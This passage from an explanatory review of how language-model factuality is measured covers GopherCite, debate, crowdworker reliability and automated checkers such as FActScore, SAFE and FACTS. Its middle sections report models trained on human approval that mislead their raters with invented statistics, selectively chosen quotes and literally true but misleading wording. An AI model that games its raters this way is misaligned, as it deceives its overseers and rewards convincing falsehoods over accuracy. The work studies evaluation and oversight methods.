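| Gopher, no evidence | – | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

59.3% of GopherCite's answers passed the first test, but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% must have passed without being truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

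The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were untrue but thought the quotes supported them in a sense. So the 37% overstates how often quotes fooled people, and clearer instructions would probably reduce it. A second cause is harder to remove. Hardly anyone publishes a page to say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model with the true answer has nothing to quote. Requiring a quote then favours a false answer with evidence over a true one without. GopherCite did better when someone had written about the misconception. For example, it correctly answered that people use all of their brain, and quoted an article that rejects the 10% myth.

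The evidence for some other true claims doesn't fit in a short quote either. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupations.

WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA, where its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because different raters judged the two systems under different procedures. Still, training on quoted evidence evidently doesn't have to produce scores as low as GopherCite's. Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's scores to Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. WebGPT could also search again when the first results were poor, whereas GopherCite had to use what Google returned for the original question.

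Choosing the best of many candidates can make misleading quotes more common. Suppose every candidate answer to a question is false because no page states the true one, and 5% of candidates come with a quote that would convince a rater. A single answer would then mislead the rater 5% of the time. If a reward model that perfectly predicts the rater chooses among 16 candidates, the rater is misled whenever at least one is convincing, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. With 64 candidates, the probability is 96%. The same selection method raised GopherCite's score from 50% to 80%, but on questions like this it would pick the most convincing false answer.

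### Whether models learn to convince raters

Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect by changing the answers themselves. The general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards whatever people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

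For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. The model, with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the model's outputs before and after training. Each person saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They paid each person $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

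In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model was correct. The model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
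| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, people made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

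The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics about open-access publishing, and the person judging it cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer.

Constrained sampling would have blocked the invented quotations but allowed the selected fragments, because those were genuine. The experiment is therefore some evidence that approval can reward selective quotation. It isn't a direct test of GopherCite's method, since nobody asked raters whether a particular quote supported a particular claim. Wen and colleagues' judges also had the whole source but too little time to read it, while GopherCite's raters saw only a short quote from the page. The passages given to the judges averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words,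 which takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result. They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their counter-evidence partial, but argue that the bugs alone put the conclusions in doubt. In a LessWrong post, they add that they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how strongly ordinary training creates this incentive.

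*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compares models before and after RLHF, is consistent with Wen and colleagues' claim. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. Paltering, or misleading people with statements that are literally true, increased by 4.1%. A genuine but selective quote is a form of paltering, and checking that the words appear in the source wouldn't catch it.

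### Debate and independent search

Nakano et al., Menick et al. and Glaese et al. all suggest debate as a remedy. One model presents evidence for a claim, another presents evidence against it, and a person decides. In the Tarn Bridge example, the second model would earn its reward by finding the council's page. Debate could also deal with claims that no quote can establish. For example, a rater could accept that no US president was an AI researcher if a model rewarded for finding one had failed.

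This works only if the opponent finds the missing evidence and the judge understands why it matters. The evidence was mixed when Glaese and colleagues wrote. They cite one study in which criticism written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, and another in which explanations for and against an answer did not make people more accurate.

More recent experiments are somewhat more favourable to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues its case, on factual claims about COVID-19. Consultancy puts people in a similar position to GopherCite's raters, who see only evidence that the model selected. People judged the claims significantly more accurately after a debate. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among those who already held mainstream beliefs, so debate was less helpful to people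 who were more likely to start with false beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A difference that large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise could easily be chance (p = 1.0). The baseline is what the judges believed before the debate, so some of the improvement might have come from reading any relevant evidence, even from one side.

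Debate doesn't reliably make language models better judges. In one condition of the same study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. A developer who wanted to replace human judges would have to test each model separately. All these figures measure how well judges decide, not whether a model trained on their verdicts would learn to choose fairer evidence or just to win more debates.

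The other remedy is to let raters search for themselves, as LaMDA's raters did. This brings back the work that quoted evidence was meant to save, but raters could research only a random sample of the answers marked as supported, to estimate how many are false. The correctness check on Sparrow did this on a small scale, except that it covered all factual answers.

Random searches could also change what the model learns if the penalties were large enough. Suppose raters research one answer in ten and detect every misleading quote in the answers they research, while an undetected one earns the model one point. If L is the penalty for being caught, the expected reward for a misleading quote is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L. "I don't know" earns zero, so it becomes the better choice only when L exceeds nine points. If raters detect only half of the misleading quotes they research, L has to exceed 19.

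## How reliable crowdworkers' verdicts are

Every groundedness score so far depends on raters' verdicts on whether claims are supported, and GopherCite and Sparrow were also trained on such verdicts. When raters miss errors, the score is too high, and training on the verdicts rewards those errors.

### LaMDA's rating task

Thoppilan and colleagues showed each rater a conversation between "A" and "B" and asked three questions about B's response:

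1. Is the conversation understandable?
2. Does the response contain any factual claims?
3. Is the response factually correct?

A rater who answered "No" to the second question had to write a justification, which made it less tempting to skip the checking. For the third question, the rater had to look up every factual claim with a search tool and then follow these rules:

| What the rater finds | Answer |
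|---|---|
| No inaccurate information | Yes |
| Any information that isn't the general consensus according to Search | No |
| A link that the rater can't open or verify | No |
| Some factual information that nobody could objectively verify | Not Sure |
| Debated or controversial information, or no consensus that is easy to find | Not Sure |

Three raters judged each response, and the majority decided.

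The LaMDA paper defines groundedness as support from authoritative sources, but these rules mostly measure agreement with search results. Raters don't have to name the page they relied on. Suppose three tourist sites say that the fictional Tarn Bridge opened in 1874, while the council that owns it gives 1881. A response that gives 1881 contradicts the consensus, so a rater who follows the rules answers "No", even though the best source supports it. Under AIS, the rater would see the council's page next to the response and pass it. The instructions mention reliable sources, and give an official website's business hours as an example, but they have no rule for cases where most other sources contradict a reliable one.

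The rules also conflict when a search finds nothing about a claim. Crowdworkers could answer "No" because the claim isn't the general consensus, or "Not Sure" because a consensus is hard to find. Thoppilan and colleagues don't explain how "Not Sure" affects the score. Suppose that out of 100 responses with claims, the majority answers "Yes" for 70, "No" for 20 and "Not Sure" for 10. Groundedness is 70% if "Not Sure" counts as unsupported and 78% if those responses are left out. That gap is larger than the 5.3 points that learning to search added to LaMDA's groundedness.

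Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers and made only limited efforts to compare crowdworkers' ratings with experts' or to refine the instructions. They did more for the safety ratings, having ten people try out several versions of the task and four experts label 100 conversations as a reference for checking the crowdworkers. The paper describes nothing similar for groundedness, so it gives no estimate of how often the raters behind the 73.2% score were right.

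### What a majority vote adds

Suppose each of three raters is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A majority vote of three raters raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% if they err independently. But raters who use the same search engine often read the same top result. If that leads all three to the same verdict on half the items, voting doesn't improve accuracy on that half, and overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896, or 84.8%.

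| Raters | Independent mistakes | Same verdict on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% |

The last column can never pass 90%, however many raters the developer hires.

Voting lowers accuracy on difficult items that most raters get wrong. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four items out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth, perhaps because it is a popular misconception. Their average accuracy is 80%, and a majority vote of three raters is right 84.8% of the time. On the difficult items, however, the vote is right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rater, because it overrules the minority who caught the error. With eleven raters, accuracy on these items drops to 25%, while overall accuracy barely changes, at 84.9%.

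### Correcting a measured rate

If a developer knows how often raters make each kind of mistake, they can correct the score. Let g be the true share of supported responses, a the share of supported responses that raters accept, and b the share of unsupported responses that they accept. The measured rate m is

m = a × g + b × (1 − g)

With g = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the measured rate is 0.54 + 0.12, or 66%, which is six points too high. Solving for g gives the correction:

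g = (m − b) / (a − b) = (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60

Rater errors also shrink the differences between models, because the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by a − b. If LaMDA's raters had these error rates, the measured scores of 57.9% for the pretrained model and 73.2% for the full one would correspond to true rates of 46.5% and 72.0%. The true improvement would then be 25.5 points, compared with the measured 15.3.

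To estimate a and b, the developer needs a sample of responses with trustworthy verdicts, usually from experts. Any error in the estimates carries over to the corrected score. If b were really 0.2, a measured 66% would mean a true rate of about 65.7%, and the correction to 60% would have made the score less accurate. The comparison between two models also assumes that raters spot both models' errors equally well, which may not hold if one model sounds more confident.

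### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident a model sounded and measured how many factual errors raters noticed. They gave five language models the same kinds of task, such as summarising a news article or explaining how to make sloe gin. They added hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, then marked each answer for several kinds of error, with instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google.

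To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and less than a tenth of those in authoritative ones. They found a little over half of the errors in cautious answers, which contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

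The researchers' figures are rough. If they split their 300 examples evenly among the five writing styles, each figure is based on about 60 answers and has a margin of error of around 10 points. They also knew what they were testing. But sampling error can't explain the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

A more confident model can therefore score higher without being more accurate. In the earlier example, if confident wording raises b from 0.3 to 0.4, the measured rate rises from 66% to 70% while the true rate stays at 60%.

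Training could encourage assertive wording, because raters liked it. Hosking and colleagues asked other crowdworkers to score each answer's overall quality, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. Refusing a request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

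### Measuring agreement

Researchers often report how well raters agree, because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. But raters who accept almost everything will agree most of the time by chance, so agreement statistics usually subtract the agreement expected from chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 responses. They both accept 85, both reject 5, and disagree about 10, and each accepts 90. They agree on 90% of the responses. In Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is what they would reach by answering at random in the same proportions, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

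Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, calculates chance agreement as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, so the same verdicts give a coefficient of 0.88. Kappa and AC1 differ most when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they often are for a good model. A reader who compares one paper's kappa with another's AC1 could easily conclude that the second had better raters.

Hosking and colleagues report an agreement score (AC1) of 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors. They describe both as good agreement, but the crowdworkers in their study missed most of the factual errors. Raters can agree because they all looked up the claim or because none of them did, and an agreement statistic can't distinguish these cases.

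### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

Larger crowds have done better at judging news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected because they were spreading widely, seemed likely to be misleading, or concerned health or civic matters. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The crowd consisted of 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening, and half also saw which website had published each article.

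The three professionals often disagreed. They were asked to call each article true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of articles and three different answers for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.38. These figures imply that, on average, two professionals agreed on about 63% of articles, compared with about 41% by chance.

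Everyone also rated accuracy on numerical scales. The ratings of two professionals correlated at 0.62 on average. When the crowd knew the publisher, the average rating of 8 laypeople correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, and that of 22 laypeople at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the performance of fact-checkers.

This benchmark favours the crowd, because the average of three professionals' ratings is less erratic than one professional's ratings. The ratings of a fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three as closely as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. Allen and colleagues also had four professional journalists check the same articles, and the journalists' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. So 22 laypeople agree with the fact-checkers almost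 as closely as one professional would, but less closely than a panel of professionals does.

Allen and colleagues tested whether a crowd of 26 could predict if most of the professionals would call an article true. The crowd was right for 82.6% of the articles on which the professionals were unanimous and 74.2% of the others. Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

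LaMDA's groundedness test used a much smaller crowd of only three raters per response, but they could search for evidence. Allen and colleagues suggest that laypeople might be more accurate if they did research, though they didn't test this because they wanted a fast and cheap method. A rating took 36 seconds on average, and ten ratings of an article cost about $0.90. Their result also depended on a balance of Democrats and Republicans, whose biases could partly cancel out, an advantage that a group of politically similar crowdworkers wouldn't have.

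According to *Trust the crowd*, X now uses crowd fact-checking, YouTube and TikTok have launched versions, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional programme with one. The volunteers on X choose what to check, and *Trust the crowd* cites evidence that crowd fact-checkers more often pick claims from people with opposing views. A developer can avoid this by assigning responses to raters at random.

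### Disagreement as information

Majority voting records 2–1 and 3–0 verdicts the same way. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) argues that this discards useful information, because people may disagree when an item is ambiguous or the answer options overlap, as well as when somebody is careless. The paper's method, CrowdTruth, uses the disagreement to score items, answers and workers.

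In one example, ten workers describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". A majority vote keeps only "animal". CrowdTruth divides each count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts:

√(5² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = √40 ≈ 6.32

"Animal" scores 5/6.32, or 0.79, and "dog barking" scores 0.47. The more specific description therefore survives, with a lower score.

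The same formula would give a LaMDA response a score of 1 if all three raters answered "Yes", and 2/√5, or 0.89, if one answered "No". A developer could then give doubtful responses less weight in training or send them to an expert. But three raters can produce only a few patterns of answers. Dumitrache and colleagues used between 7 and 15 workers per item, and found that quality improved and then levelled off as they added workers.

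They report better results than majority voting on four tasks, ranging from finding medical relations in sentences to describing sounds. However, they built the reference answers partly from the crowd's own annotations, which may have helped their method. None of the tasks asked whether a source supported a claim.

CrowdTruth also uses disagreement to find careless workers. It compares each person's answers with everyone else's and removes workers who constantly disagree with the rest. On a fact-checking task, this could remove the one rater who knows the subject. Dumitrache and colleagues checked a sample of the results by hand, which should catch some of these cases.

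Allen and colleagues found that the crowd was less accurate on articles the professionals disagreed about, which supports the idea that disagreement marks difficult items. Agreement doesn't show that an item is easy, though, because raters can all make the same mistake. For contested claims, a split vote may even be the correct result.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

A crowdworker can now paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested how common this was soon after ChatGPT appeared. They paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's. The classifier attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 summaries to language models, depending on how sure it had to be. Under the stricter setting, it labelled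 as human all five summaries that people had typed without pasting anything.

A follow-up a few weeks later found a similar rate on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 people and estimated that 33.3% of the summaries came from language models. Correcting for the classifier's errors, as for raters' errors above, raised the estimate to 35.4%.

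The researchers then tested countermeasures on 720 people. The rate of language model use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when they explicitly asked people not to use a model and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 people who had left strong evidence of using one, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, admitted it.

More recent figures for language-model use vary widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey in which 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%) were flagged for using language models. All of them had approval rates above 98% on earlier tasks, so a good record was no safeguard. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person.

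Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) gives a lower figure for Mechanical Turk, where chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the surveys. Prolific's researchers compared ten platforms, possibly in the same study, and the company's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports rates of 1% or less on all of them except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in that result. Both figures cover only software that completes a survey by itself, not people who consult a chatbot. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work.

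These studies had people write text or answer surveys, and none measured how often people use a chatbot to decide whether a claim is true. Such use would be hard to detect, because a "Yes" has no writing style for a classifier to recognise. Researchers who recruit crowdworkers struggle to detect chatbot use even in longer answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which surveyed such researchers, reports that 60% of those with more than five years' experience had observed language-model use, and concludes that the available signs are often unverifiable, subjective or easy to get around.

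If raters consult the same chatbot, their votes are no longer independent. If each of three raters uses it a third of the time, at least two will use it on 26% of items, and its answer will be the majority verdict on those items. If each uses it 83.7% of the time, its answer will be the majority verdict on 93% of items.

Crowdworkers who use chatbots wouldn't necessarily give worse verdicts. In the Prolific study, the summaries attributed to language models kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for human ones, although they were also more alike. A chatbot with a search tool might likewise check a date more thoroughly than a hurried person. But if three workers all relied on the same chatbot, the developer would be paying three people for what is effectively one verdict, and couldn't use their answers as an independent test of an automated checker. LaMDA's ratings avoid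 this problem because the developers collected them before ChatGPT existed.

### What improves the verdicts

The evidence for training raters is mostly indirect. The trained AIS annotators agreed fairly well, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a fixed group of trained and well-motivated raters, but they didn't test one. There is more direct evidence for selecting better raters. Allen and colleagues found that using only people with above-average political knowledge, or above-average scores on a test of analytic thinking, roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the agreement between professionals. Selecting raters this way made no significant difference with a crowd of 26.

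Gold questions are items with known answers that a developer mixes in with the rest. Hosking and colleagues used a version in which one of the two answers on screen had been written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, yet they missed most factual errors. They also tended to mark the misplaced answers as factually wrong, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. To test fact-checking, the gold questions would have to include fluent, confident answers with a false detail. Those questions would also provide the values of a and b for the correction, but only for errors that resemble the ones in the test.

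More time probably helps, but these experiments don't show how much. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of answers. Raters typically earned over £13 an hour, so most spent less than three minutes on both answers. The professionals in Allen and colleagues' study could spend up to 30 minutes on each article in their trial round, but they were also more skilled, so their results don't show how much was due to time and how much to expertise. A developer could measure the effect of time by giving the same raters two minutes for some responses and ten for others.

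Expert review helps most when it covers more than the split votes. Take the earlier example of three raters who are each right 80% of the time and always give the same verdict on half the items. The majority is wrong on 15.2% of items. An expert who never makes mistakes and rules on every split vote would examine 24% of the items and reduce the error rate to 10.4%. All the remaining errors are in unanimous verdicts, so to correct the score, the developer would also need the expert's verdicts on a random sample of the unanimous items. Real experts disagree too, as the three professionals did on about half of Facebook's articles, so at least two should judge each item in the sample.

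## Automated fact-checkers in place of crowdworkers

Human fact-checking is slow, expensive and often wrong, so developers increasingly use model judges, which are language models that assess whether a claim is true or supported. A model judge can check thousands of responses, but it also makes errors, which developers usually look for by comparing its verdicts with human ones.

### FActScore and the atomic claim

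Many current checkers follow a method for scoring biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems to write about 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into atomic claims because a sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported claims. A response's score is

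FActScore = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. A model can therefore raise its score by declining difficult prompts. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong profession costs no more than a wrong middle name.

Freelancers first labelled the claims by hand, using English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per response, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. Min and colleagues then automated the work. For each claim, their software retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to classify the claim as true or false. The table compares two versions with the human scores. The second version combines a small LLaMA model with a method that estimates how likely each word of the claim is.

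| System that wrote the biographies | Human score | ChatGPT as judge | LLaMA and word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

Min and colleagues report an error of less than two points, but this holds only if the developer picks the better checker for each system, which isn't possible for a new model without human labels. Both checkers still ranked the three systems correctly. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones. The LLaMA version made more mistakes that cancelled out, so an average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

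### One response through SAFE

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extends this approach beyond biographies by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe its steps:

1. Split the response into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Drop claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Search Google for evidence on each remaining claim.
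5. Decide whether the results support it.

FActScore could skip the second step, rewriting each claim to make sense on its own, because the person being described determined which Wikipedia page to consult. A Google search for "It opened in 1874" would find nothing useful because the query doesn't identify what opened.

Suppose a user asks about the fictional Tarn Bridge in Eskley, and a model replies: "It's a railway bridge that opened in 1874. Ada Holm designed it, and she also built the town's station. It crosses the river like a steel rainbow. Sunlight in raindrops causes rainbows." SAFE might handle the reply as follows.

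| Self-contained claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Bridge in Eskley is a railway bridge | The council's page mentions its trains | Supported |
| The Tarn Bridge in Eskley opened in 1874 | The first trains crossed in 1881 | Not supported |
| Ada Holm designed the Tarn Bridge in Eskley | The council's page names her | Supported |
| Ada Holm built Eskley's railway station | Nothing about who built it | Not supported |
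| The Tarn Bridge in Eskley is like a steel rainbow | Nothing | Not supported |
| Sunlight in raindrops causes rainbows | No search | Dropped as irrelevant |

Two of the five remaining claims are supported, which gives a precision of 40%. The three failures have little in common. The date is wrong, the claim about the station may be true, and the rainbow is a figure of speech that no source could confirm.

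The relevance check can also remove claims that should stay. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, and it dropped 11% of the 211 claims. Of the dropped claims, 58% were relevant, including the construction dates of an Italian castle in an answer about castles. The rest were tautologies or weren't claims.

### VeriScore and claims that nobody can check

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' checker, extracts only verifiable claims that describe a single event or state, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step.

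VeriScore would ignore the steel rainbow. But it has no relevance check, so it would presumably keep the claim about raindrops and find it supported. Precision would then be three out of five, or 60%. A model could exploit this by padding its answers with true but irrelevant facts.

Three annotators each compared the two methods on 120 texts, and they preferred SAFE's list of claims in only 26 of the 360 judgements. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The check would have removed some of the unsuitable claims, but probably not enough to reverse such a lopsided result.

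Even after a fact-checker leaves out uncheckable claims, a search may not settle the rest. When annotators judged 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported, so about 94% of the "unsupported" claims were inconclusive rather than contradicted. Some claims are hard to confirm because they connect two facts. A search can show that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and is a famous martial artist without showing that the victory "solidified" his reputation.

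VeriScore is still used. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on it because VeriScore suits more kinds of text than earlier checkers, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge.

### Precision, recall and the length of an answer

A model could achieve perfect precision with a single safe claim. SAFE therefore adds a measure of recall, which VeriScore also uses. If S is the number of supported claims in a response, C is the number of all its claims, and K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall, then

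precision P = S/C

recall R = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

and the score is zero if no claim is supported. The choice of K can decide which of two answers wins, as this invented example shows.

| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Long answer | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' responses to the same kind of prompt. K was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday requests to ChatGPT. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models make. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per response and averaged 43.5 out of 100, while another wrote 16 and averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter responses.

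### Whether SAFE beats human annotators

Wei and colleagues presented SAFE as better than human annotators. Song and colleagues object that its performance was tested only on FActScore's biographies, which are full of names and dates that are easy to look up. The human labels for those biographies also measure something different from SAFE's verdicts, because the freelancers decided whether Wikipedia supported a claim, whereas SAFE searches the web.

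Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. Seven, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, got that label because the relevant Wikipedia pages didn't cover them. Another three were annotation errors, typically because the information wasn't on the person's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's work at the newspaper *Românul* appeared only on the newspaper's page. A web search might well support some of these ten claims, and SAFE would then be right to disagree with the human labels.

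Whether SAFE or the annotators appear more accurate can depend on whether their disagreements are judged against the web or Wikipedia. Suppose they disagree about 200 claims. On 100 of these, the web supports the claim but Wikipedia doesn't mention it, so SAFE accepts it and the annotators reject it. On the other 100, SAFE is right 40 times and the annotators 60 times. SAFE is then right about 140 of the 200 claims if the web is the standard, but only 40 if Wikipedia is.

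| Evidence the adjudicator uses | SAFE right | Annotators right |
|---|---|---|
| The whole web | 140 | 60 |
| Wikipedia only | 40 | 160 |

With the same verdicts, SAFE wins 70% of the disputes under one rule and 20% under the other. An adjudicator who knows which verdict came from SAFE could also favour one side. Because the adjudicator sees only the disputed claims, the result can't show how often SAFE and the annotators made the same mistake.

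*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a fairer procedure to compare two model judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 990 items from three benchmarks. A human re-judged every item where at least one judge disagreed with the benchmark's label, without seeing the label. The human also re-judged a sample of items where both judges agreed with the label, which can reveal mistakes that the judges share with the benchmark. The human could answer "indecisive" if the evidence didn't settle the matter.

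The cost advantage of automated fact-checkers also depends on what the comparison includes. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the fixed instructions for SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. Running VeriScore with commercial models on 400 GPT-4o responses cost $1,038, or $2.60 per response. That isn't far below the $4 per response that Min and colleagues paid people to check shorter responses. Song and colleagues therefore trained two small open models to extract and verify claims instead.

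### Checking against a supplied document

A checker that uses open search can fail to find the right page. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by supplying the evidence. Each prompt gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Half of the 1,719 prompts are private so that developers can't train on them.

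Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge every response as a whole, and a single unsupported claim fails it, as under AIS. Each judge scores a model by the share of its responses that pass, and the model's final score is the average of the three. Jacovi and colleagues used a panel because judges favoured their own model's responses, by 3.23% on average.

The first two numeric columns of the table show the judges' errors on 402 responses with human labels. The other columns show two models' scores on the public prompts, corrected for rater errors using the previous section's method.

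| Judge | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected | Gemini 1.5 Flash, measured → corrected | o1-preview, measured → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 91% → 91% | 69% → 33% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 82% → 98% | 50% → 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 85% → 91% | 65% → 46% |

The judges passed between a third and more than half of the responses they should have failed. If their error rates are the same for both models, the average gap between the models is about 55 points rather than the measured 25. The ranking would stay the same, but o1-preview would be far less reliable than its score indicates. This correction is rough because only about 13% of the 402 responses were ungrounded, so each judge's rate of wrongly passing responses has a margin of error of around 13 points.

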